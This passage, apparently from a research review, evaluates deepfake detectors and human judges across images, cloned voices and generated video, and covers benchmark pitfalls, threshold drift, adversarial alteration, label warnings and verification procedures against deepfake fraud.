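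BitMind's 48% contrasts with the company's own tests on 36 image generators, in which Miyachi and Uys found that its detector missed only 14% of the fakes at its default threshold. The two tests used different images and possibly different versions of the detector, so neither disproves the other. A buyer should still give more weight to a blinded test by outsiders if its images are similar to the buyer's own. In a conference version of their study, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) recommend free tools for a first look at an image, but not as the only evidence.

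### Cloned voices since 2024

The audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024 is already out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that neither this dataset nor earlier ones include voices from newer generators such as Dia2 and Maya1.

Some tests use newer voices, but with recordings made for the purpose. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a detector was 94.5% accurate on genuine speech and fakes from 138 sources, almost the same as in a 2021 study. It did worse on two families of generator, missing about 16% of the voices from models that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text, and about 15% of those from diffusion models, which turn noise into speech in steps. The first family dominates open-source voice cloning, so the detector may miss forgers' fakes more often than its overall accuracy suggests.

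Companies can now compare their audio detectors on a leaderboard run by Podonos, which keeps the correct answers private. The leaderboard grew from 8 systems in May 2026 to 28 by November, including 18 commercial entries from 16 vendors, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which comes from the top-ranked vendor. Neural Defend also reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for its detector on ASVspoof 5. That would be an excellent result, but many developers have trained on similar competition recordings, so it is weak evidence that the detector would catch a cloned voice on a noisy phone line.

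### Fully generated video in 2026

The circulated videos in these studies predate the generators of 2026. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake clips with seven recent generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1, and compared them with 271 genuine ones. Each clip lasts five seconds, has no sound and shows one person speaking, for instance at a podium or in a studio. The fakes never circulated, but they imitate scenes that a political forger might choose.

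Nine academic detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. The best, GenD-PE, scored 0.697 on all the new clips together and 0.727 when averaged across generators. All nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of altered faces, and none is a commercial service, so these results don't show how well a current product would perform.

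Some detectors did worse than chance on clips from particular generators. Eight of the nine had AUCs below 0.5 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. The detector Effort had an AUC of 0.136. Another detector, PwTF-DVD, scored 0.929 on clips that the generator Wan 2.2 made from text, but 0.267 on clips from Veo 3.1.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained GenD-PE on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo 3.1, although it had not been trained on clips from either. It did not improve on Kling 3.0. When they retrained it on clips from another generator, LTX 2.3, instead, its average AUC fell slightly, from 0.760 to 0.723. A developer can therefore fix some failures with a small number of new clips, but can't easily predict which clips will work.

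BitMind pays people to make media that will fool its detectors, so the detectors continually face new fakes. Miyachi and Uys report that, at the default threshold, the April 2026 versions missed 7.7% of about 16,000 fake images and 20% of about 17,000 fake videos made in late June and early July. The test included no genuine items, so the false-alarm rates are unknown, and it was again a vendor's test of its own product.

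People also struggled with the DF26 clips. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the fakes and accepted 76.0% of the genuine clips, which would be an overall accuracy of about 64% on equal numbers of each. People who were guessing would have flagged fakes and genuine clips equally often, but the volunteers flagged only 24% of the genuine clips, so they could tell some of them apart. Shykula and colleagues nevertheless describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The volunteers' two error rates average 35.7%, almost the same as the equal error rate of GenD-PE, 35.9%.

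The volunteers and the detectors often failed on different clips. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine, which most detectors tended to score as less likely to be fake than real footage. Volunteers flagged only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a genuine video, about as often as they flagged real footage. Three detectors had AUCs of about 0.80 or more on those clips.

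## Why do good test scores fail to carry over?

A test score measures how well a detector handled the fakes and genuine recordings in that test. When the recordings it is used on differ from those in the test, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. Forgers cause one when they adopt a new generator, as do platforms when they compress uploads and phone makers when they change their cameras. Some scores are also too high because the test set contains clues that a detector won't have in use.

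### New generators

The detector DeepFakesON-Phys looks for the faint effect of each heartbeat on skin colour. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.999 on the celebrity face swaps of Celeb-DF-v2. *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) tested the same software on talking faces from seven newer generators, each of which animates a single photograph to match a soundtrack, and found an AUC of 0.576. On clips from the generator SadTalker, the AUC was 0.384, which is worse than chance.

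DeepFakesON-Phys had learned only from face swaps, and talking faces produce different signals. Its face-finding step also worked poorly on heads turned away from the camera, so it often analysed badly cropped pictures. Harraq and Aldwairi name both causes but didn't separate their effects, so a better face finder alone might recover part of the loss. In principle, the method should suit talking faces better than face swaps, because a talking face starts from a still photograph with no pulse, while a face swap is laid over real footage that can preserve some of the original person's pulse.

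They also trained their own pulse-based detector, first on all seven generators and then with one left out each time. These are four of the results:

| Generator of the test fakes | AUC if training included it | AUC if training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Real3DPortrait | 0.937 | 0.730 |
| SadTalker | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| FLOAT | 0.787 | 0.768 |
| IP-LAP | 0.617 | 0.567 |
| Average of all seven | 0.823 | 0.754 |

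Real3DPortrait's fakes were the easiest to detect when the detector had trained on them, but they caused by far the largest drop in performance when it hadn't. Apparently they carry a strong trace that the other generators' fakes lack. A high score on familiar fakes is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will do on fakes from a new generator, even one designed for the same task.

The detector may be responding to traces of rendering or compression rather than to a pulse. Harraq and Aldwairi found that other ways of extracting a signal from the videos worked about as well.

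### Compression, shrinking and enhancement

A fake usually goes through some processing before anyone checks it. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, measured the effect with more than 500,000 face-swapped images. They work for Sumsub, the identity-check company, and made the fakes with SimSwap and Inswapper, two tools that power many face-swapping apps. They tested six open-source detectors on the original fakes, then again after shrinking the fakes to at most 128 pixels, compressing them as JPEG files, or sharpening them with GPEN, an AI tool that restores faces. For SimSwap, the AUCs of five of the detectors were:

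| Detector | Original fakes | Shrunk | Compressed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.955 | 0.386 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| MAT | 0.797 | 0.830 | 0.881 | 0.763 |
| CADDM | 0.782 | 0.627 | 0.679 | 0.598 |
| RECCE | 0.567 | 0.382 | 0.522 | 0.694 |
| FaceForensics++ baseline | 0.517 | 0.629 | 0.549 | 0.202 |

SBI looks for traces of blending one face into another, and shrinking an image can erase them. The improvements in the table are harder to believe, because Pirogov and Artemev processed only the fakes and compared them with unprocessed genuine photographs. A detector could therefore score higher by recognising the processing. They suspect that this is why MAT did better on compressed fakes. On a platform that compresses every upload, a detector that treats compression as a sign of a fake would also flag genuine photographs.

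Because of this design, SBI's AUC of 0.386 applies when a forger shrinks a fake and submits it among sharp genuine photographs. If a platform shrank every image, the genuine photographs' scores would probably change too, and the AUC could be higher or lower.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, a competition for detectors of fully generated images. They processed genuine and generated images in the same way, applying one to five random distortions to each, so that detectors could not use the distortions to tell them apart. They used 42 generators and 36 kinds of distortion, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

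The choice of genuine photographs can matter as much as the processing. With SimSwap as the generator and no processing, the detector MAT had an AUC of 0.988 when the genuine photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 0.490 when they came from CelebA-HQ.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a difference between fakes and genuine items that has nothing to do with forgery. In the talking-face test, for instance, the genuine videos ran at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25. To check whether this had inflated their results, Harraq and Aldwairi converted every video to 30 frames per second. Their AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.846, so their detector evidently hadn't relied on the difference.

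Most shortcuts are harder to identify than this one, so Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a general sign of them in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*. They took large models that had learned to represent ordinary video, images or speech and, without changing them, trained a linear classifier on each model's features. Such a classifier can only add up the features with different weights. They argue that if it does nearly as well as a purpose-built detector, the test mostly measures a general understanding of video or sound.

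On AIGVDBench, a set of generated videos from 31 sources, the simple classifier had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best purpose-built detector. Eight of the top ten detectors did worse than the simple classifier. On Celeb-DF++, the newer collection of manipulated faces, the simple classifier scored 0.797 and the best detector scored 0.830. The other seven detectors scored at most 0.723. On a 2019 set of fake speech, the simple classifier had an equal error rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.0% for the best system.

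These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the simple classifier works. A large model processes its input in many layers, and Pagon and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer, then reported the one that did best on the test fakes. On Celeb-DF++, layer 6 scored 0.797 and layer 11 scored 0.483. A developer who had to choose a layer in advance would probably do worse than the published figure.

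The audit also doesn't show that the purpose-built detectors use shortcuts. Two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, and a general model may represent real signs of forgery, such as an impossible shadow. But the audit does undermine the inference that a detector with a high score has learned to recognize the signs of forgery. Pagon and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a test set run a simple classifier on it first. A new detector would then have to do well on the items that the simple classifier gets wrong.

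The classifier did best on generators whose output resembled the fakes in its training data. Adding such generators to a test set makes it look more varied without making it much harder.

### Leakage between related datasets

Leakage happens when material related to the test items gets into the training data. It is common in deepfake research because datasets share sources. FaceForensics++, for example, contains several kinds of fakes made from the same genuine videos. If a researcher holds back one kind for the test and trains the detector on the others, the genuine videos in the test will already have appeared in training.

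Collins and colleagues measured how much this can distort a comparison. They combined several detectors, either by averaging their scores or by training a new classifier on their internal features. When they held back one kind of manipulation at a time, the trained classifier led by about 2.6 percentage points of AUC, and the lead was statistically significant in all 12 comparisons. They then grouped their 22 datasets into 12 families with shared sources and held back a whole family at a time. The trained classifier's average lead fell to between −0.5 and +0.2 points, depending on how they averaged the results, and was not significant in any of the 12 comparisons.

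With only 12 families, a real lead of less than about two points could have gone unnoticed. But a researcher who used the first method would have reported a clear improvement, even though the second method gives no good evidence of one.

Such links are easy to miss. Collins and colleagues at first treated the DFDM dataset as independent, then discovered that it shared 48 of the 178 genuine videos in Celeb-DF-v2. Miyachi and Uys searched BitMind's training data for near-copies of the clips in their face-video tests and excluded those clips from the results. Including them would have changed the AUC by at most 0.017, so this leak had little effect. Their search could not rule out that the same celebrities appear in different footage in the training and test data.

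### Drifting thresholds

A threshold can stop working even if the detector still scores most fakes higher than real images. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's image detector on fakes from 36 generators, including several that fill in only part of a picture. On four of these partial-image generators, its AUC was between 0.980 and 0.992, but it missed 47% to 59% of the fakes at the default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught most of them.

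Poor ranking is a different problem, and moving the threshold can't solve it. von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran 12 academic detectors on 9,115 genuine smartphone photographs (738 for the slowest detector). They set each detector's threshold twice, both times at the equal error rate. The first time they used fakes from an older family of generators, and the second time they used newer fakes from the competition that Gushchin and colleagues organised. Five detectors looked fairly safe with the first threshold:

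| Detector | AUC on newer fakes | Phone photos flagged, threshold from old fakes | Phone photos flagged, threshold from newer fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

UnivFD caught essentially none of the newer fakes at the threshold that gave it the 0.2%. None of the 12 detectors had an AUC above 0.624 on those fakes. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed a 5% false alarm rate on the competition's own genuine images, the best detector caught only 13.5% of the fakes.

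The second threshold makes some of these detectors look worse on phone photographs than they are. If a detector barely ranks fakes above genuine images, its two error rates are equal only when both are high. Assuming equally spread, bell-shaped scores, UnivFD's AUC of 0.600 implies that both are about 43%. It flagged 39.1% of the phone photographs, so they seem no harder for it than other genuine images. The same calculation gives error rates of about 53% for Effort, but it flagged 91.3% of the phone photographs, which suggests that something about them raises its scores.

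Von Stryk and Keuper tested whether the phone's own software causes the false alarms, since recent phones merge several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise. On photographs from phones with heavier processing, two detectors raised more false alarms, four raised fewer, and the other six showed no clear difference. But hardly any of the photographs came from recent phones. In the collection of 935,399 from which they drew their sample, only 212 of the photographs they could date came from models released in 2021 or later.

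The "newer" fakes that von Stryk and Keuper used were probably not the newest either. Their batch has 17,982 genuine images, more than the competition's validation and test sets combined, so much of the batch must be training data. Gushchin and colleagues made the training fakes with 20 open-source generators and kept commercial generators for later stages.

A threshold set on general videos can also flag too many genuine clips of politicians. Cakiroglu and colleagues set thresholds on general training videos so that detectors would flag 5% of genuine clips. On genuine footage of speeches, briefings, protests and parliamentary sessions, the published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1%. Measures such as a pooled AUC or Cross-AUC can reveal this kind of drift before a detector goes into use.

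### Deliberate alteration

Test scores can also fail to carry over because someone is deliberately trying to fool the detector. Whoever uploads a clip controls its pixels and can change them slightly to alter the detector's score. A forger may do this to get a fake past the detector, while a politician who wants to dismiss a real recording may do it to get the recording flagged as fake.

*CivicBench*, a test set by Cakiroglu and colleagues, contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips. Six published detectors had AUCs of only 0.448 to 0.781 on the unaltered clips. The researchers then changed the brightness of each pixel by at most one step on a 256-step scale, which a viewer would hardly notice. After that, none of the detectors flagged more than 4.5% of the fakes, and four flagged nearly every altered real clip as fake.

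A clip keeps its label under alterations of a given size if its score is further from the threshold than those alterations could move it. Cakiroglu and colleagues call this distance from the threshold the clip's margin. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and tiny changes can move a score by at most 0.2. A fake that scores 0.8 will stay flagged whatever the forger does within that limit, but one that scores 0.6 could be altered to pass as genuine. Similarly, a genuine clip that scores 0.1 will stay unflagged, but one that scores 0.4 could end up flagged as fake.

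A developer can therefore make a detector more resistant by making its scores less sensitive to small changes, or by moving the scores of fakes further above the threshold. Cakiroglu and colleagues did both in their detector, Tau-Anchor. They started with a general image model already trained on altered pictures and trained it further on altered fakes and altered real clips. They also added a penalty for fakes that scored too close to the threshold.

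Tau-Anchor had an AUC of 0.941 on the unaltered clips. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the genuine clips, it caught 77.9% of the fakes. When the researchers allowed changes of up to two brightness steps, it still flagged 66.8%. No earlier detector flagged more than 28.9%, including those designed to resist alteration. Tau-Anchor's false alarms rose from 8% to 14% on the real clips chosen for this part of the test.

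Tau-Anchor misses about 22% of the fakes when they are unaltered, and altering them adds another 11 points. Most of its resistance to alteration seems to come from the underlying model and the training on altered clips. Removing the penalty made no significant difference at two brightness steps but lowered detection by nine points at four. Both comparisons cover only fakes that the detector had flagged at first both with and without the penalty.

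Resistance to alteration also doesn't protect a detector from other shifts. Tau-Anchor's AUC was 0.715 on official statements and fakes from the DF26 collection, and none of the six published detectors scored above 0.462.

### Training on damaged images

Developers can prepare a detector for compression and blur by damaging its training images in many ways. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested how well this works on face swaps and reenactments. The organisers gave teams 1,000 sample images, allowed any other public data, and tested the detectors on kinds of damage that the samples didn't include. Each team had 24 hours to submit its results. The organisers then ran the top seven detectors themselves on a private test set that included fakes made by another method and two more unusual kinds of damage.

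| Final place | Team | AUC on public test | AUC on private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 |

All seven scores were lower on the private set than on the public set, but the winner's fell only slightly. AntInternational had the highest public score but lost more than five points, so a buyer who had only the public results would have chosen it over the winner.

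The leading teams relied on large pretrained models and trained on damaged images. Most combined several models, though the winner, ShallowReal, used only one. The competition can't show how much the damaged images contributed, because no team had to submit a version trained without them.

Hopf and colleagues ranked the teams by AUC, partly to avoid relying on thresholds that don't transfer. The results therefore don't include a miss rate. If the scores for real and fake items were both bell-shaped with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.917 would miss about 64% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

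The largest entries are also slow. In the competition for fully generated images, one team combined two models that have 14 billion parameters in total and process about 2.2 images a second on a high-end graphics processor. A platform that receives 10 million images a day would need at least 53 such processors, which a large company could afford but a newsroom probably could not.

### Combining different detectors

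Detectors with different designs often fail on different fakes, so combining them may avoid the worst failures of each. BitMind's image detector combines four models. One of them had an AUC of 0.211 on face swaps from FaceForensics++, and each of the others fell below 0.85 on at least two of 31 kinds of fakes. The combination stayed above 0.85 on all 31.

Collins and colleagues also report that the share of videos misjudged by every detector in their set fell from 15.2% with one detector to 2.3% with four. Adding three detectors that flip coins would reduce it further, to 1.9%, because each would halve the share. The drop means only that at least one detector was right on more videos, and an operator still has to know which one to believe. Their improvement on the worst family of datasets is better evidence because it comes from the combined score.

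Averaging several models can also give worse results than using the best one alone. On a difficult part of the Sumsub images, shrunk to 128 pixels, BitMind's combination of four models had an AUC of 0.73, while one of the four had 0.83 on its own.

### Continual retraining

If detectors fail because their training data is old, developers can keep adding new fakes. BitMind, which pays people for fakes that fool its detectors, also has participants compete to build the detectors. The company builds each new version of its product on the winning detectors and trains it on the latest material. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions on the same images and videos from recent generators:

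| Version | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version was not trained on fakes from these generators, while the later versions were trained on other fakes from the same generator families. Their gains therefore show that retraining improves detection of fakes from those families, but not that the April version would do better than the November one on a generator new to both. The versions may also differ in design, so newer training data may not explain the whole gain.

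Retraining made BitMind's detector competitive on the Sumsub images. Its average AUC for the two face-swapping tools was 0.936 on the original fakes, compared with 0.857 for SBI, the best of the six older detectors. Its AUC fell to 0.799 on shrunken fakes and 0.855 on compressed ones, and MAT did slightly better on both. On enhanced fakes it rose to 0.996, perhaps because the detector detected traces of the enhancing tool. Since the genuine photographs were not enhanced, the test can't show whether the detector would flag a real selfie retouched with the same tool.

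Detectors can still perform worse on an unfamiliar type of generator. On another set of images, BitMind's detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 for 18 of 21 generators but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Hourglass produces pixels directly, without the decoding step that many image generators use. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of that step, though it had no difficulty with some other generators that lack it.

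Old training data can't explain every failure, however. At a 1% false alarm rate, BitMind's April 2026 detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, even though those videos had circulated more than a year before the company built it. It caught 58% of the fake images in the same collection.

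## Do people and procedures catch what detectors miss?

When a detector misses a fake, the person who sees or hears it may still notice something wrong. Most people are poor at this, although results vary widely between media and experiments. Procedures such as phoning the supposed caller back can work even if the fake is perfect, but there is very little evidence on how often they do.

### Spotting fakes by eye and ear

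*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval (48.9% to 62.1%) is compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to detect fakes. Accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the audio interval is too wide (38% to 83%) for this ranking to be reliable. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same average, 56.1%, across 36 studies of still images of faces, and this was significantly better than chance.

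Studies that report the two kinds of error separately are more useful here. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 2,203 students a mixture of real faces and faces from the generator StyleGAN2, after removing fakes with visible flaws. The students caught 31% of the fakes but also flagged 33% of the real faces, so they did no better than if they had guessed. Another 1,901 students did better with ten-second videos. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* reports higher detection rates for video, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* gives figures for voices:

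| Test | People | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | 31% | 67% |
| Videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | 50% | 75% |
| Videos, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 79% |
| Videos from 2026 generators, Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 53% | 76% |
| Voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

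The video results probably differ in large part because the researchers chose different fakes. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people outperformed every automated method and 98.9% of their "fake" verdicts were right, but they missed 29% of the fakes.

Listeners have become more suspicious of genuine speech. In a 2021 study, listeners caught 72.9% of the fake voices, about the same as in the similar 2026 study, but they accepted 72.7% of the genuine recordings, compared with 64.1% in 2026. Some of the drop in acceptance may come from the choice of recordings, because two of the three collections of genuine speech in the newer study appeared after 2021. Detection of fakes also varied by generator. Listeners caught only 61.3% of the fake voices from commercial services, which are easy for a fraudster to use.

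People often don't know when they are wrong. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were almost exactly as confident about fakes as about genuine videos, even though they judged the fakes less accurately. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged videos, received corrective feedback, and then judged videos again. On one of the two datasets, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Across both rounds, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

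### When nobody mentions deepfakes

In most of these experiments, participants were asked to look for fakes, which an employee on a routine call has no particular reason to do. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports 51% accuracy among people who were not looking for deepfakes, compared with 66% in an earlier experiment where people were told to look. The figures come from different studies, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

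*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested whether people notice deepfakes, using videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who watched a deepfake were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who watched only genuine videos. The researchers then warned participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, and 21.6% picked the one fake and nothing else. Among those who picked only one video, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. A warning therefore gives people some chance of finding a fake, but many will suspect genuine videos instead.

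### Forensic experts

Forensic examiners can trace a recording's source, compare copies, and measure shadows or compression instead of relying on how it looks, so students' results are a poor guide to examiners' accuracy. Chandra and colleagues' figure of 90% accuracy for examiners is an estimate, not a test result.

Even Hany Farid, the specialist who examined the disputed photograph from Israel, has begun to doubt his ability to spot fakes by eye. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which retells a June 2026 New York Times profile, reports that he has started to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He also told students at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities, but that each investigation takes time. Both statements can be true if he can no longer rely on a quick look but can still identify fakes through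 a full analysis.

Farid puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and considers it basically too late to respond after 20 minutes. If views halved every 90 seconds, only about 0.01% of a post's views would come after the first 20 minutes. Popular posts last much longer, but an analysis that takes a day, which a court can usually wait for, will still reach most viewers too late.

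### What a detector's verdict does to human judgment

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) describes two online studies with 15,016 participants. People and a leading video detector were about equally accurate (66% and 65%), but they made different mistakes. When people saw the detector's prediction and could revise their answer, their accuracy rose to 73%, although wrong predictions often made their answers worse.

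*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of experiments on AI advice, including the deepfake data. The others covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging hotel reviews. Across these tasks, people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

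A wrong "genuine" verdict can still do damage. Suppose 100 employees each hear a cloned voice, and 60 of them suspect it. If a detector then calls the voice genuine and one in five of those 60 changes their mind, the number deceived rises from 40 to 52. This estimate is rough, because the 80% figure comes from ten different tasks and combines wrong "fake" verdicts with wrong "genuine" ones. People may also rely more on AI in identity checks. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people matched faces with an AI's help and did much worse when its prediction was wrong. But they faced no consequences for mistakes, so they may have been less careful than bank staff would be.

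Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and the AI judge each item separately. If they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Asking a second person to choose between the first person's answer and the AI's is a worse way to catch fakes that a detector misses than letting the first person decide after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, whereas 80% of people kept their own correct answer after seeing the AI's advice. Using a second person still gained more correct answers than it lost, because the AI was right in most disagreements. That benefit doesn't extend to fakes that a person spots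 and the detector misses, because the detector is wrong in all of those cases.

An operator who mainly fears missed fakes could instead investigate every video that either a person or the detector flags. Suppose a detector misses 30% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine videos, and people perform as well as the students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study did on video. If their errors are independent of the detector's, 15% of fakes get past both, and the operator has to investigate 29% of genuine videos. If the same fakes deceive both, as many as 30% could get through.

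Some evidence suggests that people and detectors make different errors. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On phone videos of everyday activities, people were 78.4% accurate and the detectors 53.7%. Combining the two improved detection.

### Do people disregard a video they know is fake?

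Flagging a fake prevents harm only if people then stop relying on it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 people in total. In the second, participants watched a video of an invented official, apparently filmed in secret, admitting to taking a bribe. Beforehand, some read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some received no warning. A control group saw a version in which noise covered the confession.

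| Share who judged him guilty because of the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General warning | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific warning | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession obscured | not tested | 10.4% |

Compared with the control group, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact share is uncertain, but the other two experiments gave similar results. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the warning and said they believed the video was a deepfake, 28 still used it to conclude that the man was guilty.

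This result is harder to interpret because the official was invented for the experiment. Some participants who knew the video was fake may still have treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the way they framed the task could explain some of the effect.

When the researchers falsely labelled the real video a deepfake, the share of viewers who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8% (right-hand column of the table). A detector's false alarm could therefore lead some viewers to doubt a genuine confession, though most still relied on this one.

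*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. In the deepfake, an invented witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. Even when the researchers also described the witness as a convicted fraudster, about half of the influence remained. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label on a busy feed might reduce the influence less.

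*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports the most favourable result for labels. In its memory test, 204 people watched labelled videos of Joe Biden and later correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real ones. But people can remember that a video was fake without disregarding it, as Clark and Lewandowsky's 28 participants demonstrate. Fact-checks had a similar limit in the study of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, where Petrova reports that media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect.

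The cost rule therefore overstates the value of catching a fake if it treats every flag as preventing all of the harm. If a label prevents only half the harm, a platform that only labels fakes should count only half of that harm in M.

### A correct detection that comes too late

In fraud, the timing of a warning can matter more than whether people fully believe it. Suppose a finance employee joins a video call at 2:00 with someone who looks and sounds like the chief executive. At 2:04 the caller asks for an urgent transfer of €400,000, and at 2:07 the employee sends it. At 2:09 the detector has analysed enough of the call to flag it as a deepfake. An ordinary test would count this as a caught fake, even though the warning came after the transfer.

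Ho and colleagues propose measuring whether a defence prevents the deception, using whole interactions instead of single clips:

**Attack prevention rate = attacks in which the target does not complete the harmful action / all attacks**

**Benign pass-through rate = genuine interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention / all genuine interactions**

**Decision margin = time of the decision − time of the intervention**

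In the example, the decision margin is minus two minutes. A warning at 2:05 would have had a margin of plus two minutes, but would have prevented the fraud only if the employee had acted on it. The two rates should be considered together, because a company that blocked every call would prevent every attack but also block every genuine call.

Some attacks fail even without a detector. If 80 of 100 staged attacks fail with a detector and 50 of 100 fail without one, the detector's contribution is 30 percentage points. Ho and colleagues therefore want a comparison group with no defence. They also want researchers to pair each attack with a similar genuine call, because real executives can also be in a hurry.

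They suggest that a defence could look for signs of deception in the conversation as well as in the picture and sound. In their example, a supposed chief executive demands a confidential transfer, refuses to send the usual approval form, and says there is no time to check with the finance director. Each of these can happen in honest business, but together they should make the employee suspicious, however real the caller looks.

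This proposed standard is untested. Ho and colleagues have not released a set of test calls, shown that different people would label the warning signs in the same way, or shown that looking for those signs prevents more fraud than a media detector alone. Their prevention rate also does not count a late warning as a success, although one can be valuable. Fideuram recovered more than half its money after the transfers had gone out, so a bank should probably measure recovered losses too.

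### Checks that do not depend on spotting the fake

An employee can often verify a request without judging the face or voice. Ho and colleagues recommend several such checks, but they support them with individual cases and give no measured prevention rates.

The simplest check is to hang up and call the supposed executive on a number the company already had, which works however good the fake is. It fails if the number came from the fraudster's own message, or if the fraudster has taken over the executive's phone account. It also takes time and some courage, which is why fraudsters insist on urgency and secrecy. The call must also reach the person whose identity is in doubt. At Fideuram, the finance director could have phoned his chairman and received an honest confirmation, because the fraudsters had deceived the chairman too.

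Asking a question based on shared knowledge can expose an impostor during a call. In 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked the caller to name a book that Vigna had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. The answer to such a question must be something that a stranger can't find on social media or in stolen e-mails. The method is little use between people who have never met, and the employee has to be suspicious enough to ask. The Ferrari case shows that the method can work, but we can't tell from one success how often it does, because attacks that it failed to stop may never have become public.

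For large payments, a company can require a second approver. If a fraudster has a 30% chance of deceiving each of two people, and they check the request independently, the chance of deceiving both is 9%. But if the second person approves because the first one did, the chance is still close to 30%. Both approvers could also be deceived by the same fake video call. A second approval therefore helps most when the second approver verifies the request through a different channel.

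Meeting in person is slower but much harder to fake. Ho and colleagues describe a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan in 2026 who withdrew when the employer required an in-person meeting. Later checks linked the submitted identity to a real executive. An employer can reasonably require a finalist to attend in person, but a bank with customers nationwide would lock out some honest people if it did the same.

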